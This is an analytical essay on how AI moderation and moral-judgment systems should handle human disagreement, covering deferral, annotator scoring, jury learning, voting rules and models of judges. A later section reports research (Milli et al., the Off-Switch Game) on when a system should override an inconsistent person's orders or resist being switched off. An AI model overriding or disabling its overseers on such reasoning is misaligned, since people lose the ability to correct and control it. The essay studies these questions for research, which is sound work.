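A system can withhold divisive answers only if it recognizes them. On the most divided Reddit dilemmas, models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by about 30 percentage points or more. Those models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested models also mentioned a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their verdicts. Ten values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of those the models mentioned, while people's ten most common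 values made up 35.2% of theirs.

Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the models values to judge by. They recorded which values commenters cited on each topic, drew a few of them at random for each response, and told the model to apply them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 to 5.

The 5-point figure is less impressive than it looks because the majority's share in the most divided of the study's five groups was between 50% and 60%, so a model that always divided its responses evenly would be off by at most 10 points there. The result is good evidence that the adjusted models gave divided responses where people disagreed, but it doesn't show that they could identify which side had more support. Recognizing the division may be enough for withholding answers, though. The value profiles also came from comments on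 the same collection of dilemmas, which may have made the task easier than it would be on new questions.

Models can also learn to state how divided people are. In Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, two models with 8 billion parameters learned to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. The first stage of training put more weight on the label where annotators agreed and more on explaining the ambiguity where they didn't. The second rewarded the model when its confidence matched the share of annotators who chose its label. This table gives the average gap between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares for one of the models, Qwen-3:

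| Task | No extra training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on disagreement | Trained on disagreement about sentiment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Training on disagreement clearly helped, and the model kept or slightly improved its accuracy on the majority label. Much less of the benefit carried over to a task it hadn't trained on. The gap also includes mistakes about which label is more popular, so it doesn't measure only how well the model recognizes division. Each text had only three to six annotators. If people in general are split 55/45, a panel of five will still divide 4–1 or 5–0 about 39% of the time, so some divisive texts will look settled in the training data.

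Lu and colleagues didn't test moral verdicts, and their models always answer. A developer would still have to decide what the system should do when its confidence is 0.55.

### When 55% would remove a comment and 45% would keep it

The following example and the reply to it do not come from a published study. Suppose 55% of a platform's moderators would always remove comments containing a certain insult, 45% would always keep them, and the system has these figures. The system can either remove every such comment or pass each one to whichever moderator is on duty.

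| | Machine always removes | Moderator on duty decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two identical comments get different outcomes | 0% | 49.5% |
| Average share of moderators who disagree with the outcome | 45% | 49.5% |
| Comments removed out of 1,000 | 1,000 | About 550 |

When the machine hands the decision to a moderator, the outcome depends mostly on who is on duty. Two users who post the same words on different days have about an even chance of getting different decisions, and the average decision is slightly less popular than the machine's. If moderators also contradict themselves, as participants did about 19% of the time on a kidney pair that divided them evenly, the same moderator will sometimes treat identical comments differently.

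One objection is that the machine would impose one side's view on everyone. The 45% of moderators who would keep the comments would lose all 1,000 cases, whereas if the moderators decide, each view prevails roughly in proportion to its support. Deferring to the moderators also protects against getting every case wrong. If the comments should be kept, the machine gets all 1,000 cases wrong and the moderators get about 450 right. If they should be removed, the machine gets all 1,000 right and the moderators about 550. The machine does better on average whenever removal is more likely than not to be right, but someone who especially fears a uniform mistake could reasonably prefer the moderators.

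This reply is a serious objection to letting a machine settle a divisive question by default, but it gives much less support to handing each case to one person. A machine that removed 55% of the comments at random would provide the same proportionality and protection, and few users would consider that fair. A moderator can at least give reasons, but a colleague on the next shift would have given reasons for the opposite decision. If one moderator handles all the reports in a language, handing cases to that moderator also imposes one side's view on everyone who writes in that language.

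### Matching the policy to the source of disagreement

The better policy depends on why people's answers differ, or why they agree with each other but not with the machine.

| Source | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| People agree, but the machine's target omits something they consider | Hand over for now, check for shared bias, then correct the target |
| People are missing a fact | Withhold the answer and hand over to someone who can find the fact |
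| People make careless mistakes | Give the answer that people usually give |
| Most people would accept either answer | Choose fairly between the acceptable answers |
| People hold steady, opposed views | Abstain if nothing has to happen, and otherwise apply a rule that someone accountable has chosen |

Carelessness alone is unlikely to cause a nearly even split. If everyone held the same view, a 55/45 split would require each person to answer against it 45% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. The split doesn't show which of the other possible causes is responsible, and neither Crowd-Calibrator nor the training method of Lu and colleagues is designed to identify it. To do that, a developer would need to ask some of the same people again, let them mark every answer they accept, and find out what information they lacked.

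The case for combining the two policies is strongest when facts are missing, because withholding the answer gives someone time to find out more. The physicians who graded medical answers disagreed about twice as often when context was missing or unclear. Moderators might agree to leave an exchange of insults alone once they learn that the two people are old friends.

For steady conflicts, an estimate of how divided people are is more useful for finding questions that need a rule than for routing individual cases. If the system flags 3,000 comments containing the same insult, sending each one to whichever moderator is available would result in about 1,650 being removed and 1,350 staying online. The platform could instead decide once how to treat the insult, publish the rule and let users challenge it. The machine could then apply the rule, and moderators would have more time for comments whose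 meaning depends on context.

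## Which people the system defers to

A platform that leaves some comments to its moderators has to decide which moderator gets each one. The usual method estimates how reliable each person is on each kind of case, then picks the person most likely to match the correct label. If the majority's answer is used as the correct label, this method selects people for agreeing with the majority, whether or not they answer carefully.

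### One reliability estimate per person

Let m_j be the answer of person j. The system finds the person with the highest chance of being right and defers to them when

max_j P(m_j = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

Suppose the machine is 70% sure of its answer, while Ana is right on 80% of such comments and Ben on 75%. The comment goes to Ana. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) also gives each person a separate cost. If Ana's time costs as much as 0.10 of an error and Ben's costs 0.02, adding these to their error rates gives expected losses of 0.30 and 0.27, so the comment goes to Ben.

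In theory, adding a person can't make the best possible system worse, because the system could ignore them. In practice it can, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, discovered. With several people, the standard surrogate loss gives each of them a share alongside the answers. At its minimum, the share for answer k is

P(y = k | x) / (1 + Σ_j P(m_j = y | x)).

In the earlier worked case, the machine's two answers had shares of 0.39 and 0.17. With ten people instead of one, each right 80% of the time, the shares fall to 0.078 and 0.033. The better answer still has the larger share, but the gap shrinks from 0.22 to 0.04, which a model with limited training data can easily miss.

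When Liu and colleagues increased the number of simulated dog specialists from 4 to 20, the system's error on a large photograph collection rose from 42.74% to 48.00%. On mouse-bone images, increasing the number of real annotators from 2 to 8 raised the error from 15.17% to 16.72%. Their remedy, PiCCE, credits only the person with the highest current score among those who were right on each training case. With the larger groups, this cut the errors to 41.32% and 13.35%.

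According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, training with PiCCE lowers the scores of all but one of the people who were right on a case, so a person who starts slightly behind can fall further behind despite being just as good. Specialists in rare cases may never be chosen. The paper's method instead trains the classifier separately and gives each person an independent estimate between 0 and 1. In the paper's comparison, only this method improved on the classifier alone in every test on real data.

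According to the same paper, the standard loss gives a training case more weight when more people matched its label. If six of eight people matched it, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. If ten people judged each value question and the majority answer became the label, a question that split them 90/10 would count about ten times as much, and one that split them 60/40 about seven times. The system would therefore learn most from questions on which people already agree.

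### Deferring to someone new

Moderators join and leave, so a system may have to decide whether to defer to someone whose answers it has never seen. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* describes each person by a small set of past cases, with the person's answer and the correct label for each. One network turns this set into a numerical profile, and another uses the profile to predict whether the person will be right on a new case. During training, these predictions fill in missing answers. After deployment, a newcomer provides 50 examples.

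The researchers tested the system on ten simulated people, five of whom were not in the earlier training. Each was always right on eight of ten categories of photographs and always wrong on the other two. With 100 labeled examples per person, the combined system reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 85.8% for a system that treated everyone alike.

The method assumes that each person is reliably right or reliably wrong on a given type of case, though people don't have to agree with one another. The simulated people were designed to meet this condition, but human judges often wouldn't. If a judge reverses 16% of their answers to close kidney questions, two sample answers to the same question will conflict 16% of the time, and the system can't predict the judge's next answer from a conflicting pair. According to the paper, errors in a starting set as small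 as the newcomer's 50 examples can do disproportionate damage. Someone also has to supply the correct labels for those examples.

### Computing the correct label from people's answers

Some methods can train without a given correct label by computing a consensus label. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026), in *L2CU*, designed one for working with new people. It doesn't hand cases over. The person answers every case, and a model may then change the answer. It works as follows:

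1. **Find a consensus.** A tool called Crowdlab takes the majority answer to each case and trains a classifier on those answers. It then combines the classifier's predictions with the individual answers, giving more weight to whichever sources seem more trustworthy.
2. **Group the annotators.** For each annotator, L2CU samples 20 answers from every category of consensus label. It groups people whose answers depart from the consensus in similar ways.
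3. **Describe each group's errors.** For each group, it calculates T(c, n), the share of cases with consensus label c that members labeled n. It then draws simulated answers at these rates to enlarge the training data.
4. **Train a model for each group.** The model learns to recover the consensus label from the case and a group member's answer.
5. **Match the newcomer to a group.** The newcomer labels a small set of cases with known correct labels. L2CU finds the most similar group and checks that its base classifier is more accurate than the newcomer. Otherwise it doesn't pair them.
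6. **Revise the answers.** The newcomer labels new cases, and the group's model keeps or changes each label.

On photographs labeled by online workers, this raised the average accuracy of new people from 83.6% to 98.9%, compared with 91.8% when a single model was used for everyone. The models corrected 95.4% of wrong answers and made only 0.4% of right ones wrong. These results depend partly on having correct labels, since the researchers used known labels both to match people to groups and to score the results. They also simulated each person's test answers from that person's error rates.

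*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses Crowdlab in a system that defers to people. For each case, the system chooses the machine, one expert, or a combination of the two. It scores every option against the consensus label, and designers can set the minimum share of cases the machine should handle alone. Training leaves out cases whose consensus label has a confidence score of 0.5 or less, which could remove some of the most divisive cases on value questions.

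L2CU can also treat a minority view on a value question as an error. Suppose 70% of moderators would remove a certain insult, but everyone in Ben's group would keep it. If this insult appears in a fifth of the comments with the consensus label "remove," and the group agrees with the consensus on the rest, then T(remove, keep) is 0.2. The group's model learns to change Ben's "keep" to "remove" on the comments with the insult, and L2CU's accuracy measure counts each change as a correction.

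### Why a coin-flipper can outscore a consistent dissenter

Scoring people against one another produces the same problem when the system chooses whom to ask. Here are three moderators' scores on comments that divide people 70/30:

| Moderator | Matches the majority's answer | Matches another judge's answer | Matches own stable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 70% | 100% |
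| Always gives the minority's answer | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | No stable view |

A system that chooses judges by their accuracy against the majority label would rank the coin-flipper above a perfectly consistent member of the minority. Using another judge's answer as the target narrows the gap, but the coin-flipper still ranks higher. A member of the minority can even improve their score by being careless, because they match the majority only when they lapse. If they lapse 9% of the time, they match the majority on 9% of the comments.

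Most dissenters agree with the majority about many other things, so their overall accuracy may be fairly high. But the system estimates each person's reliability separately for different kinds of comment. It would send Ben the comments on which he agrees with most moderators and send the contested insult to someone else. His recorded accuracy would therefore be high, but his dissent would never affect a decision.

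That would be the right way to treat a radiologist who keeps missing one kind of fracture. It is wrong for Ben only if keeping the insult is a reasonable view rather than a mistake, and we can't tell which it is from whether he agrees with others.

Methods for removing spammers, people who label data without making an honest effort, can have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three ways of scoring annotators on two datasets in which the spammers were known. In one, 123 people had rated 350 items for harmful content, and in the other, 207 online workers had answered 16 survey questions about their work. The methods often removed honest people who disagreed with others. With all three methods, removing more than about 5% of participants eventually moved the average answers away from those of the honest participants.

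Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. This makes scoring by agreement even riskier. If the majority would keep 80% of comments, a moderator who clicks "keep" without reading would score 80%, while one who flips a coin would score about 50%. Common measures of agreement between annotators create a similar incentive, because a research team can raise them by dropping people who disagree with the rest, as *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out.

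One remedy is to let each group of annotators have its own correct label. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume that people in the same group share a true answer and differ from it only by mistake. They simulated 150 annotators, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Their estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a widely used method that assumes one correct label for everyone.

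This protects dissenters only if designers have put them in a group that shares their view. If the 30% who would keep the insult are spread evenly across the groups, they are a minority in each one and still look unreliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other instead of by known background, then finds a majority label for each group. But the platform then has two labels for the same insult and can act on only one.

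### Letting an operator choose the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person setting up the system choose whose views count by assigning seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The system then predicts how real annotators with those characteristics would judge a new comment. Because it doesn't consult any of them at that point, jury learning is an alternative to deferral, although a platform could fill the same seats with live moderators.

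The allocation of seats can decide the outcome. Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men would remove an insult, and women are 20% of the annotators. Then 46% of all annotators would remove it. On a jury with equal numbers of women and men, the expected share is 55%. The operator can also vary the allocation by topic, for example by giving women more seats for comments about women.

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The model combines a language model's representation of the comment, information about the annotator's groups, and a numerical profile of the annotator. Because most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, the model fills gaps with what it has learned from other members of their groups. The numerical profile captures how the annotator differs from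 those groups.

For a new comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the operator's specification. It predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. The median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors. The operator can see how often different juries would reach different verdicts, and the smallest change in jury makeup that would reverse the result.

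| Information about the annotator | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individual profile | 0.61 |

Knowing an annotator's groups produced less than a third of the improvement, so choosing a juror because they are "a woman" or "a conservative" does not determine much of the juror's opinion. The full model also made errors more equal between groups. Without information about annotators, the average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. With that information, the errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

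To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited moderators from Discord and Reddit and analyzed 16 of their juries. Compared with the original annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the representation of non-white people and 31.5 times that of non-binary people. Their verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be the more divisive ones. Some of these differences may not come from the choice of jurors, because the jury model predicted average ratings more accurately than the classifier even when the operator hadn't changed who was represented.

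Later work raises doubts about how well such models represent dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found that the more a person disagreed with others, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that person's answers. The amount of data a person had provided made no significant difference to accuracy. An operator who reserves seats for an unpopular view may therefore get the least accurate predictions for those seats. The comparison didn't include jury learning, and its measure of disagreement doesn't separate consistent dissent from carelessness. Careless answers are hard for any model to predict, so the disadvantage for consistent dissenters may be smaller than it looks.

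Newer models may also do better. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) trained about twice as fast as jury learning and performed at least as well, both for annotators in its training data and for new ones.

### What a panel of judges buys

A platform can also send a case to several live moderators and follow their vote. *Venire* (2024) presents a system for online communities in which machine learning guides this kind of panel review. If 60% of judges favor an answer, the probability that most of a random panel of nine will favor it too is

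Σ C(9, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to 9, or about 73%.

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. The probability rises slowly with the size of the panel unless opinion is already lopsided:

| Split of opinion | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |

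When 60% of a population's answers to a question go one way and 40% the other, a panel of nine judges matches the majority 13 points more often than a single judge, but takes nine times as much work. Decisions also become somewhat more uniform, as two panels would decide identical comments differently 39% of the time, compared with 48% for two single judges. These figures are the same whether the minority answers come from people who consistently disagree or from lapses, because each panel's judges are newly chosen at random.

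If a survey has already identified the majority's answer, a panel is useful mainly when its members have information that the machine doesn't. Discussion might also change their minds, but the calculation assumes that judges vote independently, and jury learning doesn't model discussion either.

### When the majority should decide

The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. With nine voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

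The 60% in the insult example is the share of moderators who favor removal, not their chance of being right. A bigger panel therefore gives a better estimate of what moderators think, but it doesn't show that they are correct. If most moderators share a prejudice, a panel of 25 will reproduce it more reliably than a single moderator.

Majority rule can also be defended as fair even if nobody knows the right answer, because it counts everyone equally and overrules as few people as possible. This defense depends on who gets to vote and whether the decision affects them similarly. When an insult targets a small group, counting everyone equally lets the people it doesn't target decide. Gordon and colleagues note that governments usually have protections against this, such as a legislature with two chambers. A platform could similarly require a majority of both women and men before removing a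 comment. In the earlier example, 55% of the equal jury would favor removal, but this rule would keep the comment because only 40% of men would remove it. Requiring two majorities makes any action harder, so it protects the women in this case only if they want the comment kept.

A majority vote also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose seven jurors rate a comment 0 for toxicity and five rate it 3. The comment isn't toxic by majority vote, but its average rating is 1.25, above the cutoff of 1 that Gordon and colleagues used. Averaging gives more influence to people who feel strongly or exaggerate.

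With more than two options, even rules that count every ballot equally can disagree. Suppose 100 moderators rank three responses to a comment:

- 40 prefer to keep it, then to add a warning, then to remove it.
- 35 prefer to remove it, then to add a warning, then to keep it.
- 25 prefer to add a warning, then to remove it, then to keep it.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first choices wins | Keep, with 40 |
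| Runoff: the two options with the most first choices face each other | Remove, by 60 to 40 |
| Condorcet: an option wins if it beats every other one head to head | Warning, by 60 to 40 over keeping and 65 to 35 over removal |
| Borda: two points for a first choice and one for a second | Warning, with 125 points to 95 for removal and 80 for keeping |
| Random judge: one moderator's first choice wins | Keep 40%, remove 35%, warning 25% |

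Under plurality, the winner is the response that 60 moderators like least. The runoff eliminates the warning, even though it would have beaten either alternative head-to-head. The Condorcet and Borda rules give the same result here, but they don't always, and some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. Picking a random judge amounts to sending the comment to whichever moderator is on duty. A warning seems the most defensible choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But its broad appeal is a poor reason to choose it if it would do nothing to protect the person insulted.

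An operator who picks both the jurors and the voting rule can strongly influence the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could seat racist jurors or exclude the people a decision affects, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its policies. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting affected people challenge it, much as parties to a US trial can object when the other side removes jurors for impermissible reasons.

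## Whether an inconsistent person should still decide

Even a well-chosen judge may reverse about one verdict in six on hard questions. A system that has seen hundreds of the judge's earlier answers might therefore know the judge's view better than today's answer reveals it. This suggests an argument against deferring:

1. A system that handles a value question for someone should serve that person's stable view.
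2. A model trained on many of the person's answers predicts the stable view better than any one answer does.
3. So the system should follow the model, even when the person now says something else.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Psychologists have tested a claim close to the second premise for more than half a century by replacing experts with models of those same experts.

### Models that outpredict the people they copy

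Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients based on 861 patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist as the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then compared both the psychologists' ratings and the models' outputs with the diagnoses.

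The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 79% of the comparisons.

A standard equation explains why a copy can beat the original:

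accuracy of the person = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

accuracy of the model = G · R_e

- G measures how closely the person's weights agree with the best possible weights.
- R_e measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome.
- R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the person's own answers. It falls when the person is inconsistent.
- C measures whatever the person correctly notices that no weighted sum captures.

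For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the model raises the correlation by about 0.07 by removing the inconsistency, and lowers it by about 0.05 by discarding the extra insight. The model is more accurate only because the gain is larger than the loss.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed most of the inconsistency. The average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly higher than the 0.33 for a model of that average.

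Later reviews found similar gains elsewhere. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 sets of judgments from 78 papers, though the abstract of the published version (2008) counts 249. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of their judgments. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, using the model instead of the person raises the chance of ranking two cases correctly from about 69% to 72%. Models had the largest advantage when researchers supplied the facts of each case and when people had little expertise. Both conditions hold when members of the public choose between kidney patients in a survey.

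But the evidence is weakest for the tasks most like value questions. Kidney choices have no measured outcome, and Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without one, as well as studies that scored one person against other people's judgments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included four tasks with a subjective standard, such as another physician's opinion. The average gain on those tasks was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.25), compared with 0.08 on 33 tasks with an objective standard.

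### Did the models capture the person's view?

A model can also predict an outcome well without representing the person's priorities. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of people with formulas whose weights came from a random-number generator. Only the direction of each weight was sensible, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. The figures are average correlations with the outcome:

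| Task | People | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

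Random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than either. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they had recovered a sound policy from each person's erratic answers, because almost any consistent formula that used the right facts and weighted each in the right direction would have worked.

The choice of weights matters more for value questions than for predictions. Suppose one judge gives years of life gained twice the weight of waiting time, and another does the reverse. If the two features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the judges' scores for patients have a correlation of 0.80, and a forecaster could often use either formula. But if the features are also normally distributed, the judges would choose different patients in about 20% of pairs. On a value question, the weights are the person's view, so a developer can't replace them with more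 convenient ones.

A direct test of the second premise would compare how well a model of a person and the person's own earlier answer predict their later answer to the same question. Lapses in the later answer would make both look less accurate without changing which is better. Research on "digital twins," language models that imitate particular people using a long record of their answers, comes close to this test. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, describe two such systems from 2024 and 2025. On questions the twins hadn't seen answered, one system matched people's answers 86% as often as people matched their own answers on a retest, and the other about 88% as often, so a person's single earlier answer was still the better predictor.

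In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that twins can reproduce average results but show little about which individuals differ from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some measures but didn't reliably fix this. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a similar limit for a model of individual evaluators, which was about as accurate as always guessing each evaluator's most common label. The model had still learned something about individual evaluators, because it correctly predicted 36–37% of the answers on which an evaluator departed from the group.

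Simulations are more consistent than people, but a simulation can misrepresent someone in the same way every time. In the current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers used interviews with 200 people to simulate each of them twice on Claude Opus 5.5. The simulations repeated 96% of their answers to a social survey, while the people repeated 80% of theirs after two weeks.

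The second premise is most plausible for routine cases that resemble many the person has already decided, but it is unproven for new and contested ones. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues also found that models make more errors about people whose judgments are unstable, and those are the people the argument is meant to justify overruling.

### Why acting on an estimate can beat obedience

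Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the argument a mathematical form. A person knows how much they value each feature of an action, and a robot (their word for any autonomous system) doesn't. In each round the person orders one action, choosing action a with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(a) / β),

where Q(a) is the action's value to the person. The number β measures how error-prone the person is. Near zero, they always order the best action, and when β is very large they order at random. The robot estimates the person's values from all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that the estimate favors.

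Milli and colleagues proved that the best such robot never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, because it can always choose to obey and departs from an order only if the evidence as a whole, including the order, favors something else. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own estimate, although it learns more slowly from their orders.

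The same reasoning works for two kidney patients. Suppose a judge expresses their stable view 91% of the time. The model gives a 95% probability that this view is A, but the judge says B. The probability that the judge's stable view is B is then

(0.05 × 0.91) / (0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.09) ≈ 35%,

so the system should choose A. If the model had started at 85% for A, the probability of B would be 64% and the system should follow the judge. The cutoff is the same as in the deferral rule: the system should overrule the judge only when the model is more than 91% confident.

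Whether a robot should override an inconsistent person depends on whether its model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model was missing some features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

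To see why missing features are so harmful, suppose a judge gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life, unless the other patient is a single parent. This exception decides 20% of pairs, but the records don't mention single parents. A model that learns only the rule about years will match the judge's stable view 80% of the time, while the judge's own answers match it 91% of the time. The judge will disagree with the model on about 25% of pairs. A system that takes the model's answers as the judge's stable view will count all of these disagreements as mistakes, including the exceptions. It will therefore estimate the judge's lapse rate at 25% instead of 9%, and overrule the judge with more confidence.

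Milli and colleagues suggest a check for missing features. For each of roughly the first ten orders, the robot tests whether any set of values could make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably incomplete and it should obey. The check worked in simulations with ten possible actions. It wouldn't help with a choice between two kidney patients, because if their recorded features differ, there is a set of weights that favors the first patient and another that favors the second. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

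Hadfield-Menell et al. found in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot gains by letting a person stop it only if its uncertainty about what the person wants outweighs the person's tendency to err. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But many people would object if the car denied a competent adult an off switch, however well it predicted the adult's wishes.

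### Authority over one's own life

Some decisions belong to a person whether or not they make them well. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a person of ordinary sense has the best claim to arrange their own life because it is theirs, not because they will choose the best arrangement available. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have, provided that acting on the right reasons is more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. On this view, a perfect model of someone's romantic preferences would have no authority over whom they marry.

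One objection to letting an inconsistent person decide is that a lapse isn't an exercise of self-government. If a patient ticks "refuse treatment" when they meant "accept," following the form does nothing for their autonomy. This is a good reason to ask the patient again, but not to rely on a prediction instead while the patient can answer.

A more serious limitation is that this justification covers only a person's own affairs. Someone who allocates kidneys or removes comments is deciding for other people, and has no personal right to do so according to their own standards.

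### Legitimate office and fair procedures

Judges who decide for others need a different kind of authority, which usually comes from holding an office. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. A jury's verdict can be binding even when it is mistaken and an outsider knows it. If Estlund is right, a system doesn't gain the right to decide in moderators' place just because it predicts their considered views more accurately than they express them.

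Estlund also denies that fairness is enough to give a procedure authority, since tossing a coin is fair too. He requires the procedure to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view and to tend to reach correct decisions more often than chance would. On value questions, nobody can measure that tendency without knowing some of the correct answers. Inconsistency makes this problem worse, because if a judge's answers on a close case are nearly random, it is hard to see why the judge should decide it rather than a coin. The best reply is that authority belongs to the procedure as a whole, so a judge who is sound on most cases can keep the authority to settle the close ones. An office whose holders answered erratically on every kind of case would lose its claim to authority.

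The appeal to office also doesn't favor humans simply for being human. A hospital board or a legislature could, through a proper process, choose a formula to rank patients. Estlund's argument counts against letting a system decide merely because it predicts well, but not against using one that a legitimate body has authorized.

### Accountability

A human judge can explain a decision, respond to an appeal and lose their job for deciding badly, but when people follow a model's decision, there seems to be nobody to blame.

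Dawes gives a reason to doubt that human judgment is the more accountable option. In 1970 he proposed that a university committee use a point system to divide fellowship cuts among departments, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realized it couldn't defend making the cuts by intuition. People can inspect and challenge a written formula, but a judge who would have answered differently next week may be inventing reasons for this week's answer.

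Accountability requires a person who answers for the decisions, but that person need not make each one. A manager who chose the model, can explain its weights and must respond to appeals is more accountable than a moderator who approves thousands of its verdicts without time to read them and so is accountable in name only.

### Understanding a verdict and revising it

Philosophers who write about moral deference ask whether people should accept moral verdicts on someone else's word. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that doing so can give a person a true belief without moral understanding. They may know that an act is wrong but be unable to explain why or apply the reason to the next case. A judge who let a model of their past answers decide would be in a similar position, even though the verdicts were in some sense their own.

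David Enoch objects in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that when our choices could wrong other people, we should reduce that risk, even if it means relying on someone else's judgment. Insisting on our own judgment would put our moral achievement ahead of the people we might harm. This seems right for kidney patients, whose interests matter more than the judge's understanding. But it supports following the model only if the model is more likely than the judge to be *morally* right. A model that removes the judge's lapses reflects the judge's views more accurately, and if those views are prejudiced, it will apply the prejudice in every case.

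Making decisions can also change what people think. Mill believed that people develop their judgment only by choosing. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, recommends that methods for learning moral preferences capture how people deliberate and learn. It leaves open whether a system should follow people's changing preferences, because the answer depends on the domain.

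A system that stops asking the judge can't follow those changes. Suppose a model matches a judge's stable view on 95% of cases today, and the judge has a 1% chance per month of reversing that view on any given case. Without new answers, the model's accuracy after t months is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.98^t. It falls below 91%, the accuracy of a single answer from the judge, in the fifth month.

The obvious objection is that patients shouldn't be harmed so that judges can develop their moral views. Judges can learn from practice cases, and a system can keep its model of their views up to date by asking them about a sample of real cases. The value of revising one's views is therefore a reason to keep consulting people, but it doesn't follow that they must decide every case.

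### Which of a person's conflicting answers binds?

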